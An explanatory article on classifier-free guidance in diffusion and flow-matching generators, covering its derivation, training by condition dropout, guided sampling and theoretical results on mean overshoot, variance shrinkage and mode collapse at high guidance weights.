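# Classifier-free guidance: how it steers generative models at sampling time, and when amplification fails

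## What is classifier-free guidance, and how is one guided sample made?

Classifier-free guidance is a way to steer a generative model, a neural network that produces new images, video, sound or other data resembling its training examples. At every sampling step, the network makes two predictions, one with a condition such as a text prompt and one with the condition blanked out. The sampler multiplies the difference between them by the guidance weight and adds the result to the prediction made without the condition. A weight above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect, so outputs match the prompt more closely than the model's ordinary outputs do and usually vary less.

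Classifier-free guidance was first developed for image generation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, presented it as a simpler replacement for an earlier technique that needed a separate image classifier, hence the name. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion all adopted it (Lu, 2026). By the end of 2024, Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) called it the most popular approach to training a conditional model in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) starts from the premise that the field still lacked an explanation of why guidance works, and derives a rule that recovers the published guidance weights of eleven models for images, video, audio, motion and world generation.

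### From noise to data

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling data. A photograph is a long list of pixel values. Adding a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every value makes the photograph slightly grainy, and after many such additions, commonly a thousand, only static remains. The training code does not have to add the noise bit by bit, because it can jump to any noise level at once:

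noisy sample = √a · clean sample + √(1 − a) · noise

Here a is a number that falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy sample and the noise level and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the mean squared error between the predicted noise and the added noise.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes generation as reversing the gradual noising. The sampler starts from pure static, the network predicts the noise in it, and the sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner version, which goes back into the network for the next step. Most of the paper's ImageNet samples took 250 such steps. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, while others are deterministic, which lets them skip steps and finish in a few dozen.

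Sampling takes many small steps because the clean image implied by the network's first prediction is blurry. The first input is almost pure noise, so a huge number of clean images are compatible with it, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them. Each step rules out some of these images, so the average gets sharper as the noise decreases.

The predicted noise has a second reading, and guidance depends on it. The score of a noisy sample x is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of its log-probability. It gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the log-probability of the whole image rises as that pixel changes, so it points towards more probable images. For data consisting of a single number from a standard bell curve centred on 0, the score at x = 2 is −2 and the score at x = 0.5 is −0.5: the further out the sample, the stronger the pull back. With Gaussian noise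 the two quantities differ only by a factor:

score = −predicted noise / √(1 − a)

A network that predicts noise has therefore learned the score as well, and removing noise amounts to moving uphill in probability.

Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that now drives many generators of images, video, speech, proteins and robot actions. Its training loop draws a noise sample and a data sample, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them as (1 − t) · noise + t · data. The network sees the mixture and predicts a velocity, whose target is simply data minus noise. Many noise–data pairs pass through the same point, so what the network learns is the average velocity there. To generate, the sampler starts at a noise sample and follows the velocity in small steps until t = 1. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) states the contrast compactly: flow matching learns a deterministic transport field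 directly, where score-based diffusion does not. (That paper also runs time from data to noise, the reverse of the usual flow-matching habit, so "early" and "late" steps need checking in every paper.)

The two families are closely related. Lipman and colleagues show that, for Gaussian noise, the velocity at a given time equals a fixed multiple of x plus a fixed multiple of the score. Guidance only adds and subtracts scores, so the same operations work on velocities.

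### Conditioning, and why it was not enough

The model described above generates a plausible image, but users can't request a particular one. To let them do so, the network can be given an extra input during training, called the condition, which may be a class label ("malamute"), a caption that a language model has turned into vectors, or a low-resolution picture to sharpen. Lu shows that the condition affects only the denoising, not the noising process. The network now predicts the noise in a sample given its condition c, and sampling with c draws from p(x | c), the distribution of data x that carry that condition.

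In theory, that is enough. In practice, as Lu points out, a network can give the condition too little weight during training or ignore it. Lipman and colleagues add that conditioning is most effective when many examples share a label, and harder when the condition is complex and rarely repeated, as with captions. Users also wanted to be able to trade variety for image quality, which plain conditioning does not let them do. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators around 2020, allowed this by restricting the random input to the generator, which gave better-looking but less varied pictures. The obvious equivalents for diffusion models, such as scaling up the score or adding less noise during sampling, gave blurry images.

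### Steering with a classifier

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol, then at OpenAI, used a second network to add the missing control over how strongly sampling favours a class. They trained this network, an image classifier, on noisy images so that it could estimate the probability of a class, p(c | x), at any noise level. At each denoising step, they computed the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the pixels. This gradient gives the direction that makes the image more recognisable as the wanted class, and they shifted the step that way by an adjustable scale.

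Two measures carry most of the evidence on whether this helped, and both rely on Inception, a standard image-recognition network.

Inception Score uses only generated images. The recognition network assigns each image a probability for every class, and the score is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the label probabilities of a single image and those of the whole set. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set covers many classes. Dhariwal and Nichol note that it does not reward variety within a class, and that a model that has memorised a small part of the training data can still score well.

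Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. Both sets go through the recognition network, and the calculation takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's internal features for each set:

FID = ‖μ(real) − μ(generated)‖² + trace(Σ(real) + Σ(generated) − 2 (Σ(real) Σ(generated))^½)

Lower is better. Poor images raise the distance, and so does missing variety, which makes FID the more balanced of the two.

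Guiding an unconditional model with a scale of 1 on the classifier gradient did not make it correctly conditional, although Bayes' rule implies that it should. The classifier assigned the finished images a probability of only about 50% of belonging to the intended class, and they did not look like that class. Raising the scale to 10 increased this probability to nearly 100% and improved FID from 33.0 to 12.0. The best results came from adding classifier guidance to a model that already took the class label as input. For such a model on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 256×256 pixels, a scale of 1 reduced FID from 10.94 to 4.59. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, fell from 0.63 to 0.52. At a scale of 10, recall fell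 further to 0.32 and FID rose to 9.11.

### Doing without the classifier

Ho and Salimans objected that classifier guidance requires training an extra network, since an off-the-shelf classifier won't work on noisy images. They also objected that changing pixels along a classifier's gradient is how adversarial attacks are made, in which tiny changes fool a classifier without changing what a person sees. FID and Inception Score are computed with a classifier, so classifier guidance may have improved these scores partly by fooling the classifier used to compute them.

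Their way out starts from Bayes' rule, which links the conditional distribution to the classifier:

p(x | c) = p(c | x) · p(x) / p(c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes p(c), which does not depend on x:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

In words, the conditional score equals the unconditional score plus the classifier gradient. Rearranged, the classifier gradient is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a model that supplies both scores contains a classifier implicitly. Classifier guidance with weight w uses ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(c | x). Substituting the difference for the last term gives the formula:

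guided = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

With w = 0, the condition has no effect. With w = 1, the unconditional terms cancel, leaving the ordinary conditional model. With w above 1, the sampler goes past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. The same formula works for scores, predicted noise and flow-matching velocities.

The algebra is exact for true scores, but a trained network only estimates them. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that the difference between two network outputs is therefore generally not the gradient of any classifier. They see this as an advantage, because a step in that direction cannot be a gradient-based adversarial attack on a classifier. They also concede that classifiers obtained by inverting a generative model often perform worse than those trained directly, and that theory does not guarantee they will guide sampling well. Lu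 argues that the implicit classifier may still be the better guide, because an ordinary classifier can get the label right from a small part of an image, while a conditional generative model has to account for the whole image.

At any weight other than 1, the guided score is not the score of the conditional distribution. *Conditional Flow Matching for Bayesian Posterior Inference* (2025) warns users who need correct conditional probabilities that guidance is not designed to produce them. Lipman and colleagues describe the exact distribution that guidance samples from as unknown. The obvious candidate is a tilted distribution, the unconditional one multiplied by the conditional-to-unconditional ratio raised to the power w.

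### Training: condition dropout

The formula needs two predictions, and two separate networks could supply them. Ho and Salimans get both from one network by hiding the condition at random during training, a trick known as condition dropout:

1. Draw a training example together with its condition, for instance an image and its label.
2. With a small probability, replace the condition with a blank, a special input that stands for "no condition".
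3. Draw a noise level and a sample of Gaussian noise, and mix the noise into the example.
4. Run the network on the noisy example, the noise level and the condition or blank, and compare its predicted noise with the true noise.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, and return to step 1.

When step 2 blanks the condition, the network's best prediction is the one that fits the training data as a whole, so it learns the unconditional score from the blanked examples and the conditional score from the rest. Step 2 is the only addition to ordinary conditional training, and it takes one line of code. In the original experiments, dropout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well, and 0.5 was consistently worse. Ho and Salimans conclude from this that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. Lu gives 10–20% as the typical range.

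### Sampling: one guided step

Once training is over, a guided sample takes the following procedure:

1. Choose the condition and the weight w, and draw a sample of pure noise.
2. Run the network on the current sample with the condition. This is the conditional prediction.
3. Run the same network on the same sample with the blank. This is the unconditional prediction.
4. Combine the two: unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional).
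5. Take an ordinary denoising step, with the combined value in place of the network's own prediction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at the next lower noise level until no noise is left.

The arithmetic of step 4 is easy to follow for a single pixel. Suppose that a flow-matching model's unconditional velocity for that pixel is 0.2 and its conditional velocity is 0.5. The difference is 0.3, and the guided velocity is:

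- w = 0: 0.2
- w = 1: 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5
- w = 3: 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1
- w = 7.5: 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45

If the sampler takes 50 equal steps, each lasts 0.02 units of time, so the pixel moves by 0.01 at w = 1 and by 0.049 at w = 7.5, nearly five times as far.

For weights between 0 and 1, the result lies between the two predictions. Above 1, it lies outside that range, so 1.1 and 2.45 are both larger than either prediction. Training pulled the network's outputs towards 0.2 and 0.5, but the training loss was never computed on 2.45. Each step starts from the sample the previous guided step produced, so at a high weight the network soon receives inputs that ordinary sampling would rarely have produced.

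If both predictions for a pixel are 0.4, the guided value is 0.4 at every w, so guidance doesn't change pixels that the condition doesn't affect. If the unconditional velocity is 0.2 and the conditional velocity is 0.1, a weight of 7.5 gives −0.55, and the pixel moves in the opposite direction from both predictions.

### The same weight under different names

Published guidance weights are not directly comparable, because papers define the scale differently. In the formula above, which Lipman and colleagues write as (1 − w) · unconditional + w · conditional, w = 1 gives the conditional model. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional, where w = 0 gives the conditional model, so their weight is always one lower for the same guidance strength. They kept the setup that had given Dhariwal and Nichol their best results, which added classifier guidance to an already conditional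 model, so their w measures only the added guidance. Instead of w, Lu writes λ, while *CFG-Zero* (2025) and *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) write ω, which the latter changes during sampling.

| Source | Symbol | Conditional model | Guidance at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipman and colleagues | w | 1 | 7.5 |
| Lu | λ | 1 | 7.5 |
| *CFG-Zero* | ω | 1 | 7.5 |
| Ho and Salimans | w | 0 | 6.5 |
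| Dhariwal and Nichol, classifier added to a conditional model | s | 0 | 6.5 |

Other sources also use γ, β or α for the guidance weight, but these letters can have other meanings. In Lu's book, γ is the dropout probability, while α and β describe the noise schedule. The quickest way to check which convention a source uses is to find the value that turns guidance off and leaves the plain conditional model. From here on, all weights use the convention where that value is 1.

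### The original experiment

Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet at 64×64 and 128×128 pixels, varying the weight from 1 to 5 and generating 50,000 images at each setting. The figures below are for a dropout probability of 0.1 at 64×64 and for 256 sampling steps at 128×128.

| w | FID, 64×64 | Inception Score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception Score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
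| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3.0 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

Inception Score rises throughout as w increases. FID improves briefly and then worsens, with its best value at w = 1.1 for the smaller images and 1.3 for the larger ones. The paper's text describes FID as decreasing with the weight beyond that point, but its tables show FID increasing, and a higher FID is worse. At 128×128, the best setting cut FID to a third of its unguided value and beat the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. At w = 5, the model also beat BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, on both measures when that GAN was set for its highest Inception Score. The guided model had an FID of 21.5 against 25 and an Inception Score of 421 against 253.

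The fivefold rise in Inception Score is weaker evidence of better pictures than it seems, because the score is higher when a classifier can label images confidently, and guidance raises the implicit classifier's confidence almost by construction. FID also reflects the loss of variety, and at both sizes it was already worse with a weight of 2 than with no guidance. The experiment still showed that a generative model can make the same trade-off as classifier guidance without any classifier gradient, so the earlier gains cannot have depended on attacking a classifier.

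A guided step usually evaluates the network twice, while an unguided step evaluates it once. The second evaluation runs the full generative model, which tends to be larger and slower than the classifier used in classifier guidance. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that this skews the comparison with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance, which used about 250 sampling steps. At 128 steps, which they consider a fair match on speed, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance. They suggested feeding the condition into the network at a late layer so that the two evaluations could share most of their computation, and later methods can avoid the second evaluation.

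## What distribution does a guided sampler actually draw from?

The usual account of guidance reads the answer off the formula. Because scores are gradients of log-probabilities, multiplying one by w corresponds to raising its distribution to the power w, and adding two scores corresponds to multiplying two distributions. On this account, guidance samples the tilted distribution:

tilted(x) = p(x) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^w / Z

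Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The ratio in brackets is proportional to the implicit classifier's p(c | x). If two images are equally common overall, but the classifier gives the first twice the second's probability of showing a malamute, then the model conditioned on "malamute" produces the first image twice as often as the second. Under the tilted distribution with w = 3, the first image appears 2³ = 8 times as often as the second.

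Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guided samplers do not draw from this distribution. If they did, the effect of any weight would be easy to predict.

### The order of tilting and adding noise

An unguided sampler ends at the data distribution because, at each noise level, the network supplies the score of that same distribution with the matching amount of noise added. To draw from the tilted distribution, a sampler would need the scores of the tilted data with noise added. Guidance instead tilts each distribution after the noise has been added, which generally gives different scores.

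A single number is enough to show this. Let the unconditional data follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the conditional data N(1, 0.5), with w = 3. Tilting combines the precisions of the two curves, where a precision is 1 divided by the variance:

precision = 3 / 0.5 − 2 / 1 = 4

mean = (3 × 1 / 0.5) / 4 = 1.5

The tilted distribution is N(1.5, 0.25). Adding noise with variance 1 turns it into N(1.5, 1.25), which is what a correct sampler would use at that noise level.

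Guidance reverses the order, adding noise first and tilting second. With noise of variance 1, the unconditional data follow N(0, 2) and the conditional data N(1, 1.5). Tilting these gives a precision of 3 / 1.5 − 2 / 2 = 1 and a mean of 2, so the guided score is that of N(2, 1). A noisy sample at 1.5 is already at the centre of the correct distribution, so its score should be 0. The guided score there is 0.5, which pushes the sample further up.

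### Where the deterministic sampler ends up

The same example can be solved for the whole trajectory. Write t for the variance of the added noise, which starts very large and falls to 0. The standard deterministic sampler, known as DDIM, follows dx/dt = −½ · score in the limit of small steps. Because t decreases during sampling, the minus sign means that the sample moves along the score. With exact scores for the two noisy bell curves, the guided equation is:

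dx/dt = 3(x − 1) / (2(0.5 + t)) − x / (1 + t)

The equation is linear in x, so every solution consists of a moving centre, which all samples share, and a deviation from it that shrinks at a common rate:

x(t) = m(t) + k · h(t)

m(t) = 3 − 1 / (1 + t)

h(t) = (0.5 + t)^1.5 / (1 + t)

Only the constant k differs from sample to sample, and the starting noise determines it. If sampling starts at a very large noise variance T, the starting point is drawn from N(0, T). Since h(T) is then close to √T, k follows N(0, 1). At t = 0, the centre is 3 − 1 = 2 and h is 0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.354, so the variance h² is 0.125. The guided sampler therefore draws from N(2, 0.125).

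The guided distribution has a mean 0.5 above that of the tilted distribution and half its variance. Compared with the plain conditional model, guidance doubles the mean and cuts the variance to a quarter. The literature calls these effects mean overshoot and variance shrinkage. The same calculation with w = 1 gives exactly N(1, 0.5), so the sampler itself causes neither effect.

The formula for m(t) also shows where the overshoot comes from. At high noise, the centre is close to 3, which is w times the conditional mean. It moves back as the noise falls, but only as far as 2.

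Chidambaram and colleagues proved a similar result for mixtures of bell curves and for mixtures of distributions with hard edges. As the guidance weight rises, the guided model samples more and more from the boundary of the conditional distribution's support, the range of outputs the distribution allows.

### A tilted distribution may not exist

Change one number in the example and let the conditional data have variance 2. The tilted precision becomes:

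w / 2 − (w − 1) = 1 − w / 2

At w = 2, it reaches zero, and above that it is negative. The supposed density then grows without limit as x moves outwards. Its integral is infinite, so no constant Z can normalise it, and the usual account does not define a distribution.

The sampler still produces a distribution, because the guided score is finite at every point. At w = 3, the deterministic sampler's output has a mean of 5 and a variance of 8, so guidance makes the output more varied than the conditional data. While the noise variance is above 1, the guided score is the score of a proper tilted distribution. Below 1, no such distribution exists, but the sampler keeps following the guided score.

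The conditional distribution can't be wider than the unconditional one for every condition, because the conditional variance, averaged over all conditions, never exceeds the unconditional variance. But it can be wider for individual conditions, and for Gaussian data with thousands of dimensions, being wider in a single direction can leave the tilted distribution undefined.

### Two samplers, two distributions

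DDPM is the stochastic counterpart of DDIM and adds fresh noise at every step. Without guidance, the two are equivalent when the scores are exact and the steps are small. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that guidance breaks this equivalence and that neither sampler produces the tilted distribution in general.

Their first counterexample has unconditional data from N(0, 2) and conditional data from N(0, 1). All the means are 0, so only the variances can differ:

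- tilted distribution: 2 / (w + 1)
- guided DDPM: (2 − 2^(2 − 2w)) / (2w − 1)
- guided DDIM: 2^(1 − w)

At w = 3, the variance is 0.5 for the tilted distribution, 0.39 for DDPM and 0.25 for DDIM. For large w, the DDPM variance is about half the tilted variance, while the DDIM variance shrinks exponentially.

In the earlier example, where the conditional data come from N(1, 0.5), the variances have the same order, and the means now differ too. The DDPM values below come from a closed formula for Gaussian data in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026).

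| w | Tilted: mean, variance | DDPM: mean, variance | DDIM: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.500 | 1.00, 0.500 | 1.00, 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.250 | 1.75, 0.194 | 2.00, 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.67, 0.167 | 1.94, 0.111 | 2.33, 0.031 |

Rescaling the output does not always fix the mismatch. In Bradley and Nakkiran's second counterexample, the unconditional data form two equally large clusters, and the condition selects one. If the clusters are far apart, tilting hardly changes the selected cluster, so guidance should have almost no effect. But noise makes the clusters overlap, and the guided score then pushes samples away from the other cluster. As a result, both samplers produce a shifted mean, and the DDIM output is also lopsided instead of bell-shaped.

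### Guidance as denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain what guided DDPM does, using Langevin dynamics. This older sampling method repeatedly takes a small step along a distribution's score and adds a little noise. If it runs long enough at a fixed noise level, its samples come to follow that distribution.

The argument needs only one identity. Write guided(w) for the guided score with weight w. Then:

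guided(w) = ½ · conditional + ½ · guided(2w − 1)

Both sides of the identity give the unconditional score weight 1 − w and the conditional score weight w. In the limit of small steps, a DDPM step moves the sample along the score at twice the DDIM rate and adds noise. The first half of the identity accounts for an unguided DDIM step on the conditional distribution. The other half, together with the added noise, is exactly one Langevin step towards a tilted version of the noisy distribution, with weight 2w − 1.

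Guided DDPM is therefore a predictor-corrector method in which the predictor lowers the noise level and the corrector adjusts the sample at the new level. The corrector targets a distribution with a tilt of 5 at w = 3 and a tilt of 14 at w = 7.5. Because it takes only one small step per noise level, the samples never converge to that sharper distribution before the target changes.

Bradley and Nakkiran tested the theorem's prediction on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They compared 200 steps of guided DDPM with an explicit alternation of 100 denoising steps and 100 Langevin steps at the converted weight. Images from the two methods looked similarly strongly guided. Adding more Langevin steps per noise level tended to improve image quality and also increased the effective guidance strength, as one would expect if a single step leaves the correction unfinished. They present these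 images as a sanity check of the theory and report no quality scores for them.

The proof does not cover DDIM, which is more commonly used. Bradley and Nakkiran left open what distribution DDIM samples from, and why the two samplers behave so similarly in practice when they differ so much in theory. Their experiment with three clusters suggests a possible answer to the second question. When they widened the clusters so that the classes overlapped more, the two samplers' outputs became more alike.

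### An exact formula for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, answered the question about DDIM with a correction to the tilted distribution:

output(x) ∝ tilted(x) · exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · ∫ g(t)² · ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dt)

The integral runs along the path that ends at x, from the lowest noise level to the highest, and g(t)² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. For w above 1, the factor lowers the probability of outputs whose paths pass through regions where the two scores differ greatly.

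In the example with conditional data from N(1, 0.5) and w = 3, the factor is exp(−2(x − 2.5)²), up to a constant. The accumulated disagreement is smallest along the path that ends at 2.5. Multiplying N(1.5, 0.25) by this factor raises the mean and reduces the variance, giving N(2, 0.125), the same result as solving the equation directly.

The usual account is right when the correction in the formula vanishes. This happens at w = 0 and w = 1, where the factor w(w − 1) is zero. The correction also drops out when the difference between the scores is the same at every x, because every path then receives the same penalty and normalisation removes it. Two Gaussians of equal variance meet this condition. With conditional data from N(1, 1) instead of N(1, 0.5), the tilted distribution at w = 3 is N(3, 1), and the deterministic sampler reproduces it exactly, with no loss of variance. For single Gaussians,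 shrinkage therefore comes from the conditional distribution being narrower than the unconditional one.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on a toy model with known scores, and the DDIM samples closely matched it. Their proof assumes that the densities are smooth and positive everywhere and that the tilted distribution has a finite total at every noise level, which excludes the example with variance 2. The formula is also hard to use directly, since finding the probability of one image requires tracing its whole path back to noise. Jiang and Ma use it mainly to design a weight that changes during sampling.

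### When variety disappears during sampling

Real conditions have several modes. For example, photographs of malamutes may cluster into dogs in snow, dogs indoors and close-ups of faces. A single bell curve cannot show which of these clusters guidance removes, so Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, model the conditional data as a mixture of bell curves of equal width, each narrower than the single bell curve that represents the unconditional data. They study a deterministic sampler with exact scores and find that sampling has three stages.

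At high noise, the modes blur together, and the conditional score reflects little more than their weighted average. Guidance pulls samples towards w times that average, which is why they move towards 3 in the one-dimensional example. Because this target is further from the origin, the samples also grow in magnitude. Jin and colleagues call this stage direction shift.

At intermediate noise, the modes separate and each sample moves towards one of them. For two modes of unequal size, Jin and colleagues proved that the smaller one keeps a region from which samples reach it, and that this region does not depend on w, so guidance at this stage doesn't redirect those samples. The smaller mode still loses samples because early guidance pulls them towards the weighted average of the modes, which lies closer to the larger one, and leaves few in the region that leads to the smaller. If 80% of the malamute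 photographs showed snow, strong early guidance would move most samples towards snow before the sampler settled any visible detail.

At low noise, each sample is close to one mode, and guidance strengthens the pull towards that mode's centre. Samples within the same mode end up closer together than they would without guidance, so even images of the same kind vary less in detail.

The theory separates two losses of diversity that a single score would combine. In experiments on large image models, Jin and colleagues found that strong guidance early in sampling reduced the variety of overall compositions, while strong guidance late made fine details more alike. These results support the theory's account of timing, but the theorems are for idealised mixtures, and the proofs for the second stage cover only two modes.

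### Magnified features and the zero-noise image

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues derived an explicit density for the case where the conditional distribution has several modes. They also represent the unconditional data by a single bell curve. They argue that unconditional image models produce much poorer images than conditional ones, so the unconditional prediction is best seen as a coarse approximation. In their model, every conditional mode has the same covariance as the unconditional curve, and all the modes lie equally far from its centre, with distance measured relative to that covariance.

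These assumptions make the derivation short:

1. Measure all positions from the unconditional centre. The unconditional velocity is then zero, so guidance simply multiplies the conditional velocity by w.
2. The multiplied velocity is the exact velocity for another mixture, in which each mode lies w times as far from the centre and has w times the variance.
3. That other mixture would need starting noise with w times the usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, so large starting values are rarer than the magnified mixture requires.
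4. Correcting for this multiplies the magnified mixture by exp(−((w − 1) / 2w) · ‖z‖²), where z is the starting noise, in suitably scaled units, that the sampler would turn into x.

The first effect is magnification, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes each mode from the average image. The correction in step 4 counteracts this. The correction is largest at z = 0, so it gives more weight to outputs close to the image the sampler would produce from zero starting noise. In one dimension, with modes at −3 and 3 and w = 3, the magnified modes are at −9 and 9, each skewed towards the centre. With more modes in more dimensions, the zero-noise image can be closer to some modes than to others, and the closer ones become over-represented.

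The concentration is limited because the coefficient (w − 1) / 2w never exceeds ½, however large w becomes. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the correction never falls off faster around the zero-noise image than a Gaussian with the covariance of the original modes. On this account, high weights cause only partial mode collapse.

This limit assumes equal covariances. In the earlier example, where the conditional curve is narrower than the unconditional one, the variance of the deterministic sampler's output is 0.5^w, which goes to zero as w grows. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that equal covariances are unrealistic, since the unconditional data should be much more spread out than the conditional data. Their bound therefore explains why guidance need not eliminate whole modes, but it can't rule out severe shrinkage within each one.

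They tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the newer text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B and on their own models trained on ImageNet classes. As the weight increased, samples moved outwards along the direction from the unconditional average to their cluster, but they showed no net movement along random directions. The distribution along the cluster directions also became skewed towards the centre, as predicted.

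Pfrommer and colleagues also tested which mode guidance favours. They chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B split its unguided images almost evenly between two alternatives, such as a subject facing left or right, or two colours of a flower. At each guidance weight, they generated images from 512 starting noises and used a vision-language model to sort them. As the weight rose, more of the images showed the same alternative as the zero-noise image, but some still showed the other even at high weights.

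Every theory in this section can explain a decline in variety, so predicting the winner is stronger evidence. The test does depend on a substitute for the zero-noise image, though. Starting from exactly zero often gave badly distorted pictures, so the test started from ordinary noise with only the coarse patterns removed.

### Does the distortion vanish in high dimensions?

The examples so far have one dimension, while an image has thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that this difference changes which distribution the sampler draws from. They proved that, at any fixed weight, the guided sampler's output approaches the true conditional distribution as the dimension d grows, with neither overshoot nor shrinkage.

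Their data consist of two classes of equal size, each a round bell curve. The distance between their centres grows in proportion to √d, while the width of each class in any one direction stays fixed. The sampler is stochastic and the scores are exact.

In this setting, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is proportional to the probability that the noisy sample belongs to the other class. Early in sampling, this probability is substantial, so guidance pushes samples towards the requested class. The pull of that class then grows much stronger than the guidance term, and the samples rejoin the paths they would have followed without guidance. Once a sample has clearly joined one class, which the authors call speciation, the probability of the other class is practically zero, so the two scores are the same and multiplying their difference by any ordinary weight has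 no effect.

At finite d, the samples do not fully rejoin the unguided paths, and an overshoot of relative size 1/√d remains. In simulations with 200 dimensions, the spread along the line between the classes stayed at 1.00 for weights of 1, 2.5 and 21. With 5 dimensions, it fell from 1.00 at weight 1 to 0.85 at weight 2.5 and 0.83 at weight 21.

Ventura and colleagues keep the exact scores and the stochastic sampler but vary the number of classes. They place M class centres at random in d dimensions and define β = log(M) / d. If M grows more slowly than exponentially with d, β goes to zero and the distortions vanish. The two-class result of Pavasovic and colleagues is a special case of this. If M grows exponentially with d, so that β stays fixed, the mean still overshoots and the variance still shrinks, however high the dimension.

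The number of classes matters because sampling goes through a phase transition. At high noise, the other classes influence the unconditional score, and guidance distorts the trajectory. Below a critical noise level, the requested class dominates and guidance stops having an effect. With relatively few classes, this level is extremely high, so almost the whole trajectory is free of distortion and early errors have time to fade. With exponentially many classes, some competing centres remain close enough to affect the score until the noise is moderate or low, which leaves too few steps to correct the distortion. In some settings, the transition never happens.

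Ventura and colleagues also consider conditions that vary continuously, with data and condition jointly Gaussian. In this case, high dimension does not reduce the distortion. Each direction in which the conditional distribution is narrower than the unconditional one behaves like the one-dimensional example, and adding more directions leaves the existing ones unchanged. They conclude that the distortion comes from overlap between classes rather than from dimension itself.

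The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they differ because of the number and separation of the classes. Which setting resembles a real generator is still in dispute. Pavasovic and colleagues extend their framework to text-to-image models by treating each prompt-image pair as its own narrow class. But that makes the number of classes very large, which can overturn their conclusion, according to Ventura and colleagues.

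Ventura and colleagues' argument that their setting is realistic also has a gap. They note that ImageNet contains around a thousand concepts and that a typical prompt combines three to five of them, so the number of possible prompts is enormous. But a thousand concepts in groups of five give at most 10^15 combinations, whose logarithm is about 35. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers, and dividing 35 by 16,384 gives a β of only about 0.002, which is in the range where their theory predicts weak distortion. Yet when they generated images from 50 prompts with this model, increasing the guidance weight moved the averages away from the unguided ones and reduced the variety.

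Counting prompts and pixels therefore cannot show whether guidance distorts a real model's samples. A likely explanation is that related prompts overlap far more than randomly placed centres do, and that images vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of values used to represent them. Both would bring real models closer to the continuous case, in which distortion persists. The high-dimensional theorem of Pavasovic and colleagues holds for well-separated classes, but it gives little reason to expect undistorted samples from a text-to-image model.

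All of these theories also assume exact scores, which no trained network has. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that in their setting any score error, however small, leads samples outside the conditional support once the weight is large enough. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a pretrained model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A weight of 3 or 5 sharpened the features of several vehicles, but at a weight of 20, patches of saturated colour hid much of their structure. Two deterministic solvers gave similar results from the same starting noise. The high-dimensional theory predicts almost no distortion for as few as ten classes in 3,072 dimensions, so either the classes are not well-separated bell curves or the errors in the learned scores matter. Pavasovic and colleagues suspect that imperfect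 scores also explain why guidance helps in practice, which a theory that assumes exact scores can't show.

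## Why do images and video improve under guidance, and what is lost as the weight rises?

If a network had learned the conditional distribution exactly, its samples at w = 1 would be as good and as varied as the training data, and a higher weight could only distort them. Real networks fall well short. In *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, Li, Wang and Qu (2025) examined conditional samples made without guidance by EDM, a diffusion model that generates 64×64 ImageNet pictures. Objects often had incoherent shapes and merged into the background. Images that started from the same noise looked alike even when their class labels differed.

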